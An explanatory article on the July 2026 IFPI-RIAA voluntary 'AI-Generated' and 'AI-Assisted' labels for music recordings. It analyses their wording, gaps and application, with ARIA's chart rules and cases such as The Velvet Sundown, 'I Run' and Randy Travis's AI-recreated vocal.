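# "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted": the label categories of the July 2026 IFPI-RIAA system for music recordings

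## What was announced in July 2026

On 10 July 2026, eight music industry organisations announced two voluntary labels for music recordings, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". The sponsors want the labels to show listeners on streaming services whether and how the makers of a track used generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces new audio, text or images from what it learned in training, often in response to a written prompt. AI-Generated is for recordings in which generative AI made all or the primary portion of the creative elements. AI-Assisted is for recordings that humans substantially made, with generative AI supplying some of the expressive elements. A labelled track gets one label as a whole, with no separate labels for its voice, instruments or artwork. There is no label for music made without AI.

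Most of what the sponsors have said about the scheme is in one joint press release, IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026), which several of them also posted on their own sites.

### The eight organisations

IFPI and RIAA led the effort, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*. The membership figures below come from the organisations themselves.

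- IFPI, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, represents more than 8,000 record companies around the world.
- RIAA, the Recording Industry Association of America, represents several hundred US music companies, from small firms to global ones, and certifies Gold and Platinum records.
- A2IM, the American Association of Independent Music, represents over 600 independently owned US record labels.
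- WIN, the Worldwide Independent Network, brings together the trade associations of independent music companies in different countries.
- IMPALA represents more than 6,000 independent music companies in Europe, by the count in IMPALA's *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Programme to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026), its copy of the joint release.
- The Grammys, the name under which the Recording Academy signed, represents some 30,000 songwriters, performers, producers and engineers and gives the Grammy Awards.
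- SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, has about 160,000 members, most famously actors but also singers and recording artists.
- The Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition of more than 180 organisations in 34 countries that lobbies for what it calls responsible AI.

Five of the eight signatories are trade bodies for companies that release recordings. Songwriters are represented through the Recording Academy and the Human Artistry Campaign, and music publishers through the Campaign, but no organisation devoted to either group signed in its own name. That may help explain why the labels cover recordings but not songs. No streaming service signed either, although listeners will see the labels only if the services agree to display them.

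### How a track reaches the listener

Distributors are companies that deliver recordings to streaming services, such as Spotify and Apple Music, on behalf of artists and record companies. An artist with a record deal gives a finished recording to the record company, which delivers it to the services, often through a distributor. An artist without a deal typically uploads the recording directly to a distributor, and some distributors accept uploads from anyone who opens an account.

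A track's audio is delivered with metadata, which is structured information such as the title, performers, writers, genre, release date and, increasingly, a statement about AI. The artist, record company or distributor fills in these fields before delivery, and the streaming service uses them to build what listeners see. Offstep, a distributor, asks creators to declare the level of AI involvement when they upload a track, because some streaming services now require distributors to pass that information on. Apple said in a newsletter quoted by AppleInsider that labels and distributors "must take an active role in reporting" AI use in what they deliver.

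Each company that handles the information has to record it in a form the next company can read, or it will be lost. Digital Data Exchange (DDEX), which sets the music industry's metadata standards, has a standard for AI disclosure that Spotify has said it will support.

The July labels depend on this chain. The sponsors described them as icons "supported by metadata and related delivery systems", and said they would work with streaming services, distributors, aggregators and standard-setting bodies to introduce them. An icon beside a track would therefore show what somebody entered in a data field weeks earlier. If the artist leaves the field blank and nobody later in the chain fills it in, the streaming service has no label to display unless it runs its own detection software on the audio.

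### Recordings and songs

The labels apply to sound recordings, which the music business treats as separate from songs. A song, or composition, is the melody, the harmony and usually the lyrics, whoever performs them. A sound recording is the audio of one particular track. The two often have different owners, and one composition can have hundreds of recordings.

"Like a Prayer," for example, was a hit for Madonna in 1989. An Australian producer has since made a new version with AI-generated vocals and drums. It had spent 16 weeks in a top 20 of Australian singles by late August 2026, with a peak at number two (Fortune, 2026). The tune and words are still the ones people wrote in the 1980s, so there is one composition but at least two recordings. The July labels are relevant only to the second recording, because of its vocals and drums, regardless of who wrote the song.

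The labels depend on how the recording was made, so neither applies when a singer and a band perform every note themselves, even if a chatbot wrote the words and melody. The sponsors said explicitly that the system does not cover generative AI in lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art "at this point", so they could add these later.

Everyday speech and some of the coverage blur the distinction between a song and a recording. Smithsonian Magazine, for instance, wrote that the icons would indicate that "a song" is AI-generated or AI-assisted, where the sponsors had written "recording". A reader could easily conclude from the word "song" that an unlabelled track has human-written lyrics, but the absence of a label doesn't show that.

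### Why the sponsors wanted labels

Vikki Oakley and Mitch Glazier, the chief executives of IFPI and RIAA, gave the main reason for the labels in a joint statement, saying that fans want to know whether and how generative AI was used in the music they listen to. According to the release, the sponsors also wanted a single approach that the whole industry could adopt, and they expected the labels to help companies comply with disclosure rules that vary by jurisdiction and keep changing.

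The other signatories added their own hopes, which differed. Harvey Mason jr., who runs the Grammys, presented the labels as a way for artists to explain how and when they use AI. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA called transparency "only the beginning" and turned to consent and fair compensation for performers. Helen Smith of IMPALA hoped for an eventual provenance system that the industry could embrace "as a quality mark". Glazier was more relaxed about AI, telling the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that many listeners enjoy AI music and only want to know which tracks have a human behind them. It is hard to see how the same icon could work well both as a quality mark, which grades recordings, and as Glazier's kind of label, which leaves that judgment to listeners.

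The sponsors cited two figures to show that the matter was urgent. Deezer, a French streaming service that runs its own detection software, had reported in April that AI-generated tracks made up 44% of all new music delivered to it. Apple Music had said that more than a third of the tracks uploaded to its platform were "100% AI".

Both figures count only tracks made entirely with AI. The AI-Generated label is broader and also covers, for example, a recording with an AI lead vocal over a human band. The sponsors gave no number for recordings that would count as AI-Assisted, writing only that "more artists are exploring" such uses. It is therefore unknown how many tracks would receive either label.

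In April, Deezer was receiving close to 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, out of an implied total of roughly 170,000 new tracks. By October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days they made up more than half of all tracks delivered, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a Deezer newsroom post. Growth may have slowed after June, though, since Deezer had already given a figure of close to 90,000 for that month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia's official charts*.

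Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In the usual form of this fraud, someone uploads tracks in bulk and uses software to play them repeatedly and collect the royalties. If the 1–3% includes such plays, and if fraud is still near 85%, then real listeners playing these tracks account for less than half a percent of Deezer's streams. Barmack (2026) wrote in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* in August that fully AI-generated tracks reportedly made up about a third of monthly uploads to Apple Music but drew less than 0.5% of listening.

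Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. A single unplayed track is enough to put someone in that group, and people who switch services may not be typical listeners. Still, AI music could take up a tiny share of listening time and yet appear in most people's collections. Its presence in collections probably matters more for labelling, because a label is useful when a listener comes across a track and wonders what it is. Deezer's figure suggests that many people have come across AI-generated tracks, whether or not they noticed. The upload figures mostly measure what suppliers send to the services, and nobody will ever hear much of that music.

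### What the sponsors promised, and what followed

The release commits its signatories to little. The scheme is voluntary, so an artist or distributor who declares nothing breaks no rule. The sponsors called their definitions "high-level guidelines" and their icons "suggested". The Wall Street Journal showed two designs, a black tile with "AI" in white capitals for AI-Generated and a white tile with a lower-case "ai" for AI-Assisted, and reported that they would appear on tracks much as the "explicit" marker does now. The labels "will be available for use in the near future", but the release gives no start date and names no streaming service that had agreed to show the icons. It also includes no procedure for checking a declaration or settling a dispute over one. Oakley and Glazier said they expect to offer fans additional information as adoption grows and the technology changes.

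None of this is unusual for a first announcement. A voluntary scheme can work well enough where suppliers want to be honest. It is weakest against the people behind much of the upload volume, because someone who uploads thousands of tracks to collect fraudulent royalties has no obvious reason to disclose that AI generated them.

Within three weeks, new chart rules put pressure on suppliers to declare AI use. On 30 July IFPI (2026) issued principles for official music charts, a day after a group of companies including Sony Music, Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group had proposed them. Among other conditions, a recording developed with generative AI may chart only if its suppliers signal that use to consumers on streaming platforms, in line with any applicable law or "industry labelling standards". IFPI applied the principles to the charts it runs directly, in Latin America, the Middle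 East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and said it was working to extend them to more than 20 national chart programmes. When the companies made their proposal, Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) remarked that such a condition would make the labelling scheme "somewhat less voluntary" for anyone hoping to chart. That seems right, but the condition puts no pressure on suppliers who don't care about the charts.

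The most detailed official guidance on the two categories comes from Australia. On 25 August the national record industry body, ARIA (2026), announced that it would use the July definitions to decide which recordings may enter its charts, starting with the chart dated 31 August. The accompanying questions and answers give examples of the kind that the July release mostly lacks (ARIA, 2026). A recording with a human lead vocal and AI backing vocals counts as AI-assisted. AI mastering, AI drum machines and short AI samples in the background are too minor to affect eligibility. Anyone who submits a release to ARIA must now answer a question about generative AI.

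ARIA also tightened the definition of an AI-Assisted recording, from one that humans "substantially" create, as in the July release, to one that they create "almost entirely" and in which AI plays only a minor part. ARIA consulted IFPI and other international bodies about how to carry out the change, so its interpretation deserves some weight, but it is that of only one national chart. Neither IFPI nor RIAA has endorsed it as the meaning of the labels, and a streaming service or distributor elsewhere could set a different threshold without contradicting the July text.

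Neither IFPI nor RIAA appears to have published a start date, final icons or fuller guidance on the labels by early December 2026. The copy of the press release on the site of the independent network WIN, *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Program to Distinguish Generative AI*, still had the words "near future" that month, though organisations seldom update press releases. The Australian charts have nevertheless been applying the definitions of the two labels since the end of August.

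## The wording of the two labels

The two definitions total about 70 words, and a single word can determine which label a recording gets. The full text is on IMPALA's website.

### AI-Generated

A recording is AI-Generated if generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion" of its creative elements. The sponsors gave three examples: a lead vocal generated by AI, a "key instrumental performance" generated by AI, and "entirely prompt-generated" music, in which software turns a typed description into a finished track.

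The word "or" joins the examples, so any one of them makes a recording AI-Generated. An AI lead vocal is enough even if people played every instrument, as is an AI performance on a key instrument even if a person sang.

The list is also open-ended, since the sponsors introduced it with "for example". If a producer arranges forty short AI-generated sounds into a track and none is a key part on its own, the track matches none of the three examples. It is still AI-Generated if the sounds together make up the primary portion of its creative elements.

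Work that people do on the audio after it is generated doesn't seem to affect the label, even if someone picks the best of a hundred versions and spends a week mixing it. The definition depends on what generated the creative elements and has no exception for choosing or polishing them. ARIA takes the same view for the Australian charts, where human mixing, mastering, equalisation and editing do not make an AI-generated recording eligible.

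### AI-Assisted

The AI-Assisted label covers a recording that humans "substantially" created and that "expresses human creativity", but for which generative AI supplied "some expressive elements". The definition's second sentence adds that humans "performed the lead vocal and primary instruments".

The second sentence is more useful because anyone who was in the studio knows who sang, while people can disagree about whether a recording expresses human creativity. It also corresponds to the first two examples of AI-Generated, so an AI lead vocal makes a recording AI-Generated and rules out the AI-Assisted label.

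Taken literally, the same sentence is hard to apply to some ordinary music. An instrumental has no lead vocal, so that requirement presumably does not apply. In electronic music, a producer may enter every note with a mouse, which may not count as performing. If it doesn't, a house track with human-programmed synthesisers and one AI backing vocal would fit neither label. The sponsors are unlikely to have intended that, so programming probably counts as performing.

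The sponsors gave no examples of AI-Assisted recordings, and some journalists described the category in their own words. ArtistDirect's *Global Music Industry Launches AI-Generated Music Labels* (2026) listed "arrangement, mixing, or sound design" as uses of AI that the label would identify. None of these appears in the official definition. AI mixing may not qualify, since software that balances the volume of the instruments does not clearly supply an expressive element. Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026) described AI-Assisted recordings as substantially human ones that incorporate generative AI "during the creative process". That description would cover a singer who asked a chatbot for lyrics, although the article correctly notes that lyrics are outside the scheme.

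ARIA's examples are a safer guide, though ARIA wrote them for its own charts. They include AI backing vocals, AI parts on a few non-primary instruments, and AI tools that materially change a human performance, such as software that turns a sung line into an instrumental one.

### Four questions for sorting a recording

Four questions, asked in order, are enough to sort most recordings. They are based on a reading of the July text; neither IFPI nor RIAA appears to have issued an official test.

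1. Did generative AI produce or alter any of the sound on the recording? If not, the recording gets no label, whoever or whatever wrote the song.
2. Did AI generate the lead vocal, a key instrumental performance, or the entire track from prompts? If so, the recording is AI-Generated.
3. Did AI generate the primary portion of the creative elements in some other way? If so, the recording is AI-Generated.
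4. Did AI supply any expressive element, while humans substantially made the recording and performed its lead vocal and primary instruments? If so, the recording is AI-Assisted. If AI did nothing expressive, the recording gets no label.

The order of the questions matters in the few cases that might fit both definitions. The sponsors included no rule for such cases, and asking the questions in this order results in the stronger label. That seems the safer choice for a scheme meant to inform listeners, though a supplier who preferred the weaker label could fairly object that the text doesn't require the stronger one.

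The fourth question will probably be the hardest to answer in a studio, because many recordings pass through an AI tool and the sponsors did not explain when the result becomes "expressive".

### The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music turned out to be AI-generated, is an easy first case. It released two albums on Spotify in June 2025, *Dust and Silence* and *Floating on Echoes*, according to Berklee College of Music's explainer *The Velvet Sundown*. The music was folk and country in the style of Crosby, Stills, Nash & Young. The band's Spotify page named four invented musicians, including a "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer" called Gabe Farrow (The Fader, *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story*, 2025).

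Reddit users grew suspicious when the group's songs kept appearing in their Discover Weekly playlists, which Spotify compiles automatically, and they could find little about the group elsewhere. Deezer flagged the music as 100% AI-generated. A post on X that mxdwn attributed to the band said every chord and lyric was human. Berklee describes a hoaxer who posed as the band's spokesman on a fake X account and fooled Rolling Stone, among others, so the post may not have come from the people behind the music.

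The people behind the project admitted using AI in early July, on the 3rd according to Berklee and on the 5th according to The Fader. Their new Spotify biography, quoted in American Songwriter's *Viral Indie Rock Band With Over 1 Million Monthly Spotify Listeners*, described the project as directed by people and made "with the support of artificial intelligence". It described the music, voices and lyrics as "generated with the assistance of artificial intelligence tools". At its height the band had more than 1.4 million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here*.

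The recordings are AI-Generated under the July definitions, although the words "support" and "assistance" make them sound AI-Assisted. Generative AI produced the sound, so some label may apply. It also produced the voices, including the lead vocal, which is enough for the stronger label. Human direction would not change the result, because AI-Assisted requires human performers and the biography mentions none. The AI-written lyrics and AI-made band pictures do not affect the label either.

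With a correct label, listeners would have learned that AI made the recordings, but the biography beside them could still have introduced four musicians who did not exist. Somebody would have had to declare the AI use, and the people behind the project might well have declared nothing while their page still listed Gabe Farrow as the singer. The sponsors also did not explain whether suppliers should label recordings that were already on streaming services when the scheme began.

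### "Key", "primary" and the missing percentage

The Velvet Sundown's music is easy to label because AI made all of it. When a recording has both human and AI parts, its label depends more on the exact wording of the definitions. The sponsors referred to "key" performances in one definition and "primary" instruments in the other, but did not define either word.

If "key" and "primary" mean the same thing, the definitions fit together well. If they don't, some recordings could fit both labels or neither. Suppose a human singer and band record a song, and AI adds a memorable saxophone solo. The solo may well be a key performance, which would make the recording AI-Generated. But the primary instruments are arguably the guitar, bass and drums, which humans played, so the recording would also fit AI-Assisted. A song with a quiet AI keyboard part throughout may fit neither definition, if the keyboard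 is a primary instrument but the part is too unremarkable to be a key performance.

The sponsors probably meant both words as "main". Journalists took "key" that way. Music Business Worldwide wrote of the "main instrumental takes" and ArtistDirect of the "principal instrumental part". This reading leaves less room for disagreement, but two honest suppliers could still differ over whether a saxophone solo is a main part.

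The wording sets no percentage for the "primary portion". A percentage would need something to count, and the obvious choices, such as the number of parts, give odd results. If a song has a human singer, guitarist, bassist and drummer, plus twenty AI-generated background layers, AI made 20 of the 24 parts, or 83%. Yet humans performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments, which points to AI-Assisted. If an AI singer is backed by ten human musicians, AI made one part in eleven, or 9%, but the recording is AI-Generated. The sponsors' examples therefore depend more on the importance of a part than on the number of parts. That is closer to how people listen to music, but importance is a matter of judgement, and the person judging it will often be the one who has to declare the result.

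ARIA has adopted the definitions without settling these points. Its definitions page repeats the July wording, and the charts code that ARIA (2026) issued in August excludes recordings in which AI generates "the entirety or the primary portion" of the creative elements, again without giving a percentage. In its published answers, ARIA explains "substantially human made" as meaning that human creative input is "the primary driver of the work", but does not define "primary". ARIA says it assesses each recording on its own facts and expects this "to get harder before it gets easier".

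Decisions on real recordings could gradually clarify the terms, as court rulings do for vague laws. ARIA will have to make such decisions, but it tells only the rights holder and will not publish a list of the recordings it has assessed or excluded. Producers and distributors, in Australia or elsewhere, will therefore have no earlier decisions to consult when judging whether an AI bass line, for example, is "key".

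Complete Music Update wrote in late July that there was still much debate about how much human involvement separates assistance from generation, and that the trade bodies had only "started to suggest some guidelines". That is still a fair description. Some vagueness may be sensible, because the scheme has to cover opera, drill and ambient music, and a fixed percentage would tempt suppliers to count parts in whatever way suited them. But the trade bodies could easily have given a few more worked examples, especially for instruments.

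### AI-Generated and "wholly AI"

The definition of AI-Generated is broader than the sponsors' description of it. In the introduction to their definitions, they wrote that the labels would help listeners distinguish "wholly AI recordings" from those on which human artists used AI "in limited ways". Under the definition, however, one AI lead vocal is enough for a recording to be labelled AI-Generated, even if people play every instrument.

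The same mismatch exists in Australia. ARIA announced that "wholly AI-generated tracks" could not enter its charts, but in its published answers it also excludes any track with an AI lead vocal.

Some press accounts have made the confusion worse. ArtistDirect's *RIAA and IFPI Launch Voluntary AI-Labeling System for Music Tracks* (2026) described AI-Generated as a label for tracks "produced entirely by AI from a text prompt". That is only the last of the label's three examples, and it leaves out AI lead vocals and principal instrumental parts, which the same outlet had correctly included two days earlier. Music Business Worldwide reported all three examples but then described the black icon as the one for "fully AI-generated music".

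Suppliers have to apply the definitions of the two labels, which are much more specific than the sponsors' introduction. A supplier who relied on the introduction could reasonably but wrongly choose AI-Assisted for a recording with a human band and an AI singer.

The sponsors did not explain why a single AI part is enough for the stronger label. One possible reason is that many listeners regard the singer as the artist, so a recording with an AI lead vocal seems artificial to them even if a skilled human plays the drums. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA also signed the announcement, and its members have an interest in a strong label for recordings that use AI in place of a singer.

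### Tracks with no label

A listener can't tell from a missing label whether a track was made without AI. The track may contain AI that the labels don't cover, such as AI-written lyrics or a studio tool too minor to count as expressive, or the supplier may not have declared AI use that calls for a label.

A track may also appear without a label because the streaming service doesn't show the labels, in which case a missing label doesn't indicate whether AI was used. Three days after the announcement, Hypebot reported that no major streaming service had announced plans to adopt the labels. According to Music Business Worldwide, the Digital Media Association (DiMA), which represents Spotify, Apple and other streaming companies, welcomed better data about AI but did not say whether its members would use the two labels.

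ArtistDirect reported on 18 July that the framework would mark "every track" with an indicator of how its makers used AI. This was wrong because suppliers can decline to take part and the scheme has no mark for recordings made without AI.

A third label for human-made recordings would let honest suppliers distinguish their work from tracks whose makers declared nothing. But it too would depend on the supplier's word. Someone who now leaves the field blank for a track made with AI could tick "human-made" instead, which would give listeners false information.

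### The icons

The suggested icons are a black tile with "AI" and a white tile with "ai". Neither contains the word "generated" or "assisted", so listeners have to learn that capitals mean more AI and small letters mean less. A listener who sees only one of the icons has nothing to compare it with.

The designs could also cause practical problems. Screen readers, which read text aloud for blind people, may pronounce "AI" and "ai" identically unless the streaming service adds a description. On an app with a dark background, the weaker label's white tile would stand out more than the stronger label's black one. These problems are easy to fix, and services may redraw the icons anyway, since the sponsors only suggested them. Suno, a company whose software generates music and which major record companies are suing over copyright, argued that artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming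 services should help decide how AI disclosures appear to listeners, rather than AI developers alone.

Most accounts compare the icons with the marker for explicit lyrics. Smithsonian magazine wrote that they would look and work much like the parental advisory sticker, which record companies began using more than 35 years ago. A month before the announcement, Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, argued in an opinion piece that an AI marker could be "similarly obvious" to the prominent explicit-content marker Spotify and Apple already put on tracks.

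The comparison with the explicit marker is a good guide to the AI labels' size and position, but a less helpful guide to their meaning. The AI labels have two levels, while the explicit marker has one, and they depend on how people made the recording, which a listener often cannot check. A listener who doubts the explicit marker can play the track and hear the swearing.

### One label per track

Oakley and Glazier, the heads of IFPI and RIAA, called the labels an "immediately understandable and easily scalable approach to transparency". With a single label per track, the supplier makes one choice, the streaming service needs room for only one small icon, and the listener has only two symbols to learn. Because the label applies to the track and not the album, an artist who uses AI on one song doesn't have to label the others.

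Both labels are broad. A track that someone made in a minute from a typed prompt gets the same black AI-Generated tile as a track by a human band with an AI singer. The tile may be enough for a fan who avoids AI voices, but it doesn't show whether a real drummer played. AI-Assisted could cover one AI harmony in a final chorus, or AI strings, brass and backing singers behind a human trio.

Separate tags for the voice and the instruments would preserve these differences, as some streaming services' categories do, but suppliers would have more fields to fill in and more chances to make mistakes. As a compromise, the system could keep the simple icon and put the detail in metadata that listeners could open. DiMA has already asked for fuller and more reliable AI information to accompany recordings.

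The sponsors wrote that the labelling should evolve with technology and legal requirements. Oakley and Glazier acknowledged "the many ways AI is being used creatively" and said they "expect to offer fans additional information", but did not specify what information or when. A sensible first addition would be who or what sang the lead vocal, since that is the first example in the definition of AI-Generated and can determine the label by itself.

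## Recordings with an AI or AI-altered lead vocal

An AI lead vocal makes a recording AI-Generated. This rule is easy to apply when a model produced the singing from typed words. It is harder to apply when a person sang the part and a model then changed the voice, because neither definition mentions that method, and parts of both seem to fit it.

### Synthesis and voice conversion

Synthesis creates a vocal without a singer. A user supplies lyrics or a description of a song, and sometimes a melody, and the model produces finished singing, including the length of each note, the breaths, the vibrato and the sound of the voice. Suno's software, for example, turns a typed prompt into a complete track with vocals.

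Voice conversion re-creates a real vocal performance in a different voice. Developers typically train a model on recordings of the voice they want, with the music removed, until it can reproduce that voice's timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two singers apart on the same note. Somebody then sings the new song. The software extracts the words, pitch, loudness and timing from that performance, and the model generates new audio that follows them in the new voice. The original singer decides when each note starts and where it bends, but the finished track may contain none of the sound they recorded.

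Some generators are hard to place in one group because they accept both a recording of someone singing and a written prompt. A model that follows the recording loosely may change the phrasing or the tune as well as the voice.

A synthesised lead vocal is clearly a "lead vocal performance generated by AI", the sponsors' first example of AI-Generated. Voice conversion, in which AI alters a vocal that someone sang, is harder to classify, and news reports often don't make clear which method a producer used. For instance, PBS's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* described the hit Australian version of "Like a Prayer" as having "AI-generated vocals", which could mean either. The recording is AI-Generated if nobody sang the part, but if somebody did, the vocal may not be enough to earn that label, though the AI drums might be enough.

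### "I Run"

Haven is a British dance project led by the producer Harrison Walker, who made "I Run" with Jacob Donaghue. The track spread on TikTok and reached streaming services in October 2025. According to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025), many fans thought the singer was the British star Jorja Smith, who posted a video saying she wasn't on it.

The makers say Walker sang the part himself and used Suno to turn it into a woman's voice. He said he had prompted the software for a "soulful" sound, according to Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race*. FAMM, the record label Smith owns, agreed in a statement quoted by Mixmag that "a male vocal was recorded" and then manipulated with AI.

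Complex reported that Walker and Donaghue said they had not referred to Smith's voice when they transformed Walker's. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*, however, FAMM alleged that Walker had used AI to sound like Smith and said it would seek a share of the royalties. FAMM also believed that AI had written the lyrics and melody.

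Streaming services removed the track in mid-November after receiving takedown notices. The law firm CMS listed the senders as RIAA, IFPI and the Orchard, which distributes Smith's records. According to Beck's *The music industry is getting used to AI*, the complaint was that the song misrepresented another artist and infringed copyright. Neither allegation depends on how much of a recording AI made, so the notices don't show how RIAA and IFPI, which led the labelling scheme eight months later, would have labelled "I Run".

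By the makers' account, the original "I Run" would probably have qualified as AI-Assisted if the labels had existed, assuming people also made the instrumental parts. Walker sang the lead vocal, and Suno changed how it sounded. But it is unclear how closely Suno's output followed his singing. The makers told Billboard the step was "AI-assisted vocal processing", which sounds like a filter on Walker's voice. They also said they had prompted Suno for "soulful vocal samples", which sounds more like a request for a new vocal with Walker's as a guide. If Suno invented much of the phrasing, AI-Generated would be the better label.

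In late November Haven released a new version with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and it entered the UK Top 40. This recording needs no label unless AI made some other part of it. That would be true even if FAMM were right that AI wrote the song, since the labels don't cover lyrics or composition. It would also be true if Aragon had copied her phrasing from the AI vocal, because the definitions depend on who performed the part, not who or what came up with it.

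### "Where That Came From"

The country singer Randy Travis had a stroke in 2013 that left him with aphasia, which limits his ability to speak. In May 2024 he released "Where That Came From", his first new music in more than a decade. Cris Lacy, the co-president of Warner Music Nashville, had the idea of re-creating his voice with AI. Travis's wife, Mary, recalled that the couple "were all over that", according to ABC News' *With help from AI, Randy Travis got his voice back*.

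Another singer, James Dupré, provided the performance. According to American Songwriter's *Who Is James Dupré* (2024), he had recorded the song around 2011 with Travis's longtime producer, Kyle Lehning, but that version never came out. Holler described Dupré as a "surrogate" whom the record company brought in to sing the new song. The earlier date is more likely, since Warner Music Nashville itself wrote that Dupré had recorded the song without releasing it. The recording's IFPI-RIAA label would be the same in either case.

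Developers in London built two models of Travis's voice from recordings he made between 1985 and 2013, one using 12 isolated vocal tracks and the other using 42. Lehning fed Dupré's vocal into the models, which took about five minutes to analyse it. He estimated that the first result was "70, 75%" of what listeners now hear. He and the engineer Casey Wood then picked the best parts of each model's output, adjusted the speed of the vibrato, and slowed and relaxed some phrases to suit Travis, whom Lehning called "a laid-back singer". Warner Music Nashville wrote that Lehning and Travis spent months on the vocals together.

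Dupré sang the song, the models replaced his voice with Travis's, and two people who knew Travis's singing well corrected the result. Travis helped to make the recording but did not sing on it. Everything Nash's *Randy Travis Uses AI to Release ‘Where That Came From’* included the words "It's Still His Vocal" in its headline, although only the voice is Travis's, not the performance.

The text again supports AI-Assisted, more strongly than for "I Run", because a complete human performance existed about a decade before the models did and the producer has described in some detail what was done to it. The definition requires only that "humans" performed the lead vocal, not that the singer be the artist named on the track, so Dupré's performance satisfies it. But a listener who knew the definition and saw the AI-Assisted icon beside Randy Travis's name would naturally conclude that Travis had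 sung the song.

### Is a converted vocal human or AI-generated?

The argument that a converted vocal is human depends mainly on the word "performance". The sponsors wrote "lead vocal performance generated by AI" when they could have written "voice". In a conversion, a person performs the song, deciding how long to hold a note or when to hurry a line, and the model copies many of those decisions. The wording "Humans performed the lead vocal" in the definition of AI-Assisted is then literally true. The new voice can count as one of the "expressive elements" for which that label allows AI.

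The opposite argument depends on the word "generated". A voice-conversion model produces the lead vocal that listeners hear, and the AI-Generated definition is about the creative elements "of the recording", which is a piece of audio. In a pop song, the voice may well be the most important of those elements. The voice on "I Run" made people think of Jorja Smith. The sponsors' introduction also gives this argument some support, because they wanted to set apart recordings on which human artists used AI "in limited ways", and replacing the lead singer's voice for an entire song is hardly a limited use.

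Neither IFPI nor RIAA appears to have published guidance on this point. ARIA has come closest, including "a translation using a voice-to-voice or voice-to-instrument tool" among the changes to a human performance that it accepts as AI-assisted. "Translation" here probably means conversion, not putting lyrics into another language, because the phrase also covers voice-to-instrument tools. ARIA also wrote that its chart rules exclude "a recording with no human performance at its centre". "I Run" and "Where That Came From" both began with a human performance.

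Even ARIA's guidance leaves it unclear how to label an AI-altered lead vocal, because it doesn't specify whether its voice-to-voice example covers lead vocals or only smaller parts. Its stricter definition also limits AI to a minor part, and using a model to change the lead voice throughout a recording may exceed that limit.

A union contract gives the human reading some indirect support. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, part of its contract with record companies, defines a "Synthetic Voice" as an AI voice that sounds like a real singer but not like anyone in particular. The definition excludes digital manipulation of an artist's actual voice, so Walker's altered singing on "I Run" would not count as synthetic. However, the union and the companies wrote the definition for matters such as pay, and it does not govern the IFPI-RIAA labels.

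On balance, AI-Assisted fits slightly better when the model closely follows a human lead vocal, because both definitions refer to the performance and ARIA has listed voice conversion under AI-Assisted. A supplier could still defend choosing AI-Generated. If the model also made up much of the phrasing or melody, AI-Generated fits better.

This reading leaves a loophole. A supplier who wanted the milder label could mumble through a song once, have a model turn the result into polished singing, and declare that a human had performed the lead vocal. That claim would be hard to disprove from the finished audio. The sponsors could narrow the loophole by requiring the converted vocal to keep most of the original singer's timing and pitch, or they could put all converted lead vocals under AI-Generated. The second rule would be easier to apply, but it would give "Where That Came From" the same label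 as a track made from a one-line prompt.

### Consent and imitation

Travis agreed to the re-creation of his voice, while Smith had no part in "I Run". This difference doesn't affect the labels, because neither definition mentions whose voice a model imitates or whether that person agreed. If a stranger had trained a model on Travis's old records without asking him and used it to convert Dupré's vocal, the result would get the same label as the authorised version. A recording by a human impersonator who sounded just like Travis would need no label.

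A correct label could make an imitation more believable. Haven promoted "I Run" on TikTok with the hashtag #JorjaSmith, and a spokesperson told Billboard that the project was "just embracing that it does sound like her", according to The Fader. If those videos had led people to a track marked AI-Assisted, some could have concluded that Smith was the singer and that AI had only polished the recording. FAMM called for clear labels on AI material so people could choose whether to listen to it. The July system could help them make that choice, but it wouldn't have addressed FAMM's other complaint, that Haven's team could have told the public Smith wasn't on the track.

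Imitating a singer with AI can raise several legal issues. According to Complete Music Update, training a model on a performer's records involves copyrights in the recordings and songs, while using the voice in a new track probably involves the performer's publicity or personality rights in most countries. The UK has no such rights, but a singer there could still sue for "passing off" if someone misled the public into thinking that a track was the singer's own. Both Suno and Warner have accepted that using an artist's voice in AI output requires the artist's consent.

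Venable (2026), a law firm, argued in August that the terms "AI music" and "generative AI" group together uses with very different risks, from a mastering assistant to a clone of a living performer's voice. The two labels separate some of these uses by how much AI contributed, but they do not distinguish authorised voice clones from unauthorised ones. IFPI addressed this difference in its chart principles, which require recordings made with generative AI to comply with the law on personality rights. A recording with an unauthorised clone could therefore be correctly labelled but ineligible for a chart that follows those principles.

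SAG-AFTRA called transparency "only the beginning" when it signed the July announcement, mainly because of its concern about consent. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, repeated the union's principle that nobody should use AI to "replace, imitate, or exploit artists without consent and fair compensation".

The union's contract with record companies already has rules of this kind. A company must get an artist's consent before it releases a recording that features a "Digital Voice Replica" of that artist, unless the US Constitution's free speech protections cover the use. The consent must be in a separate document with a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and an artist now generally gives it for one project at a time. The company must also pay the artist. If the artist has died without giving consent, the company must try to get it from whoever represents the artist's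 rights.

These rules wouldn't cover every imitation. A voice counts as a replica only if its makers created it exclusively from recordings of one artist and use it to intentionally re-create that artist. The models of Travis's voice appear to meet that description, but a general music generator such as Suno's probably doesn't, even if its output sounds like a particular singer. The contract also binds only the companies that are party to it, so an independent producer could ignore it.

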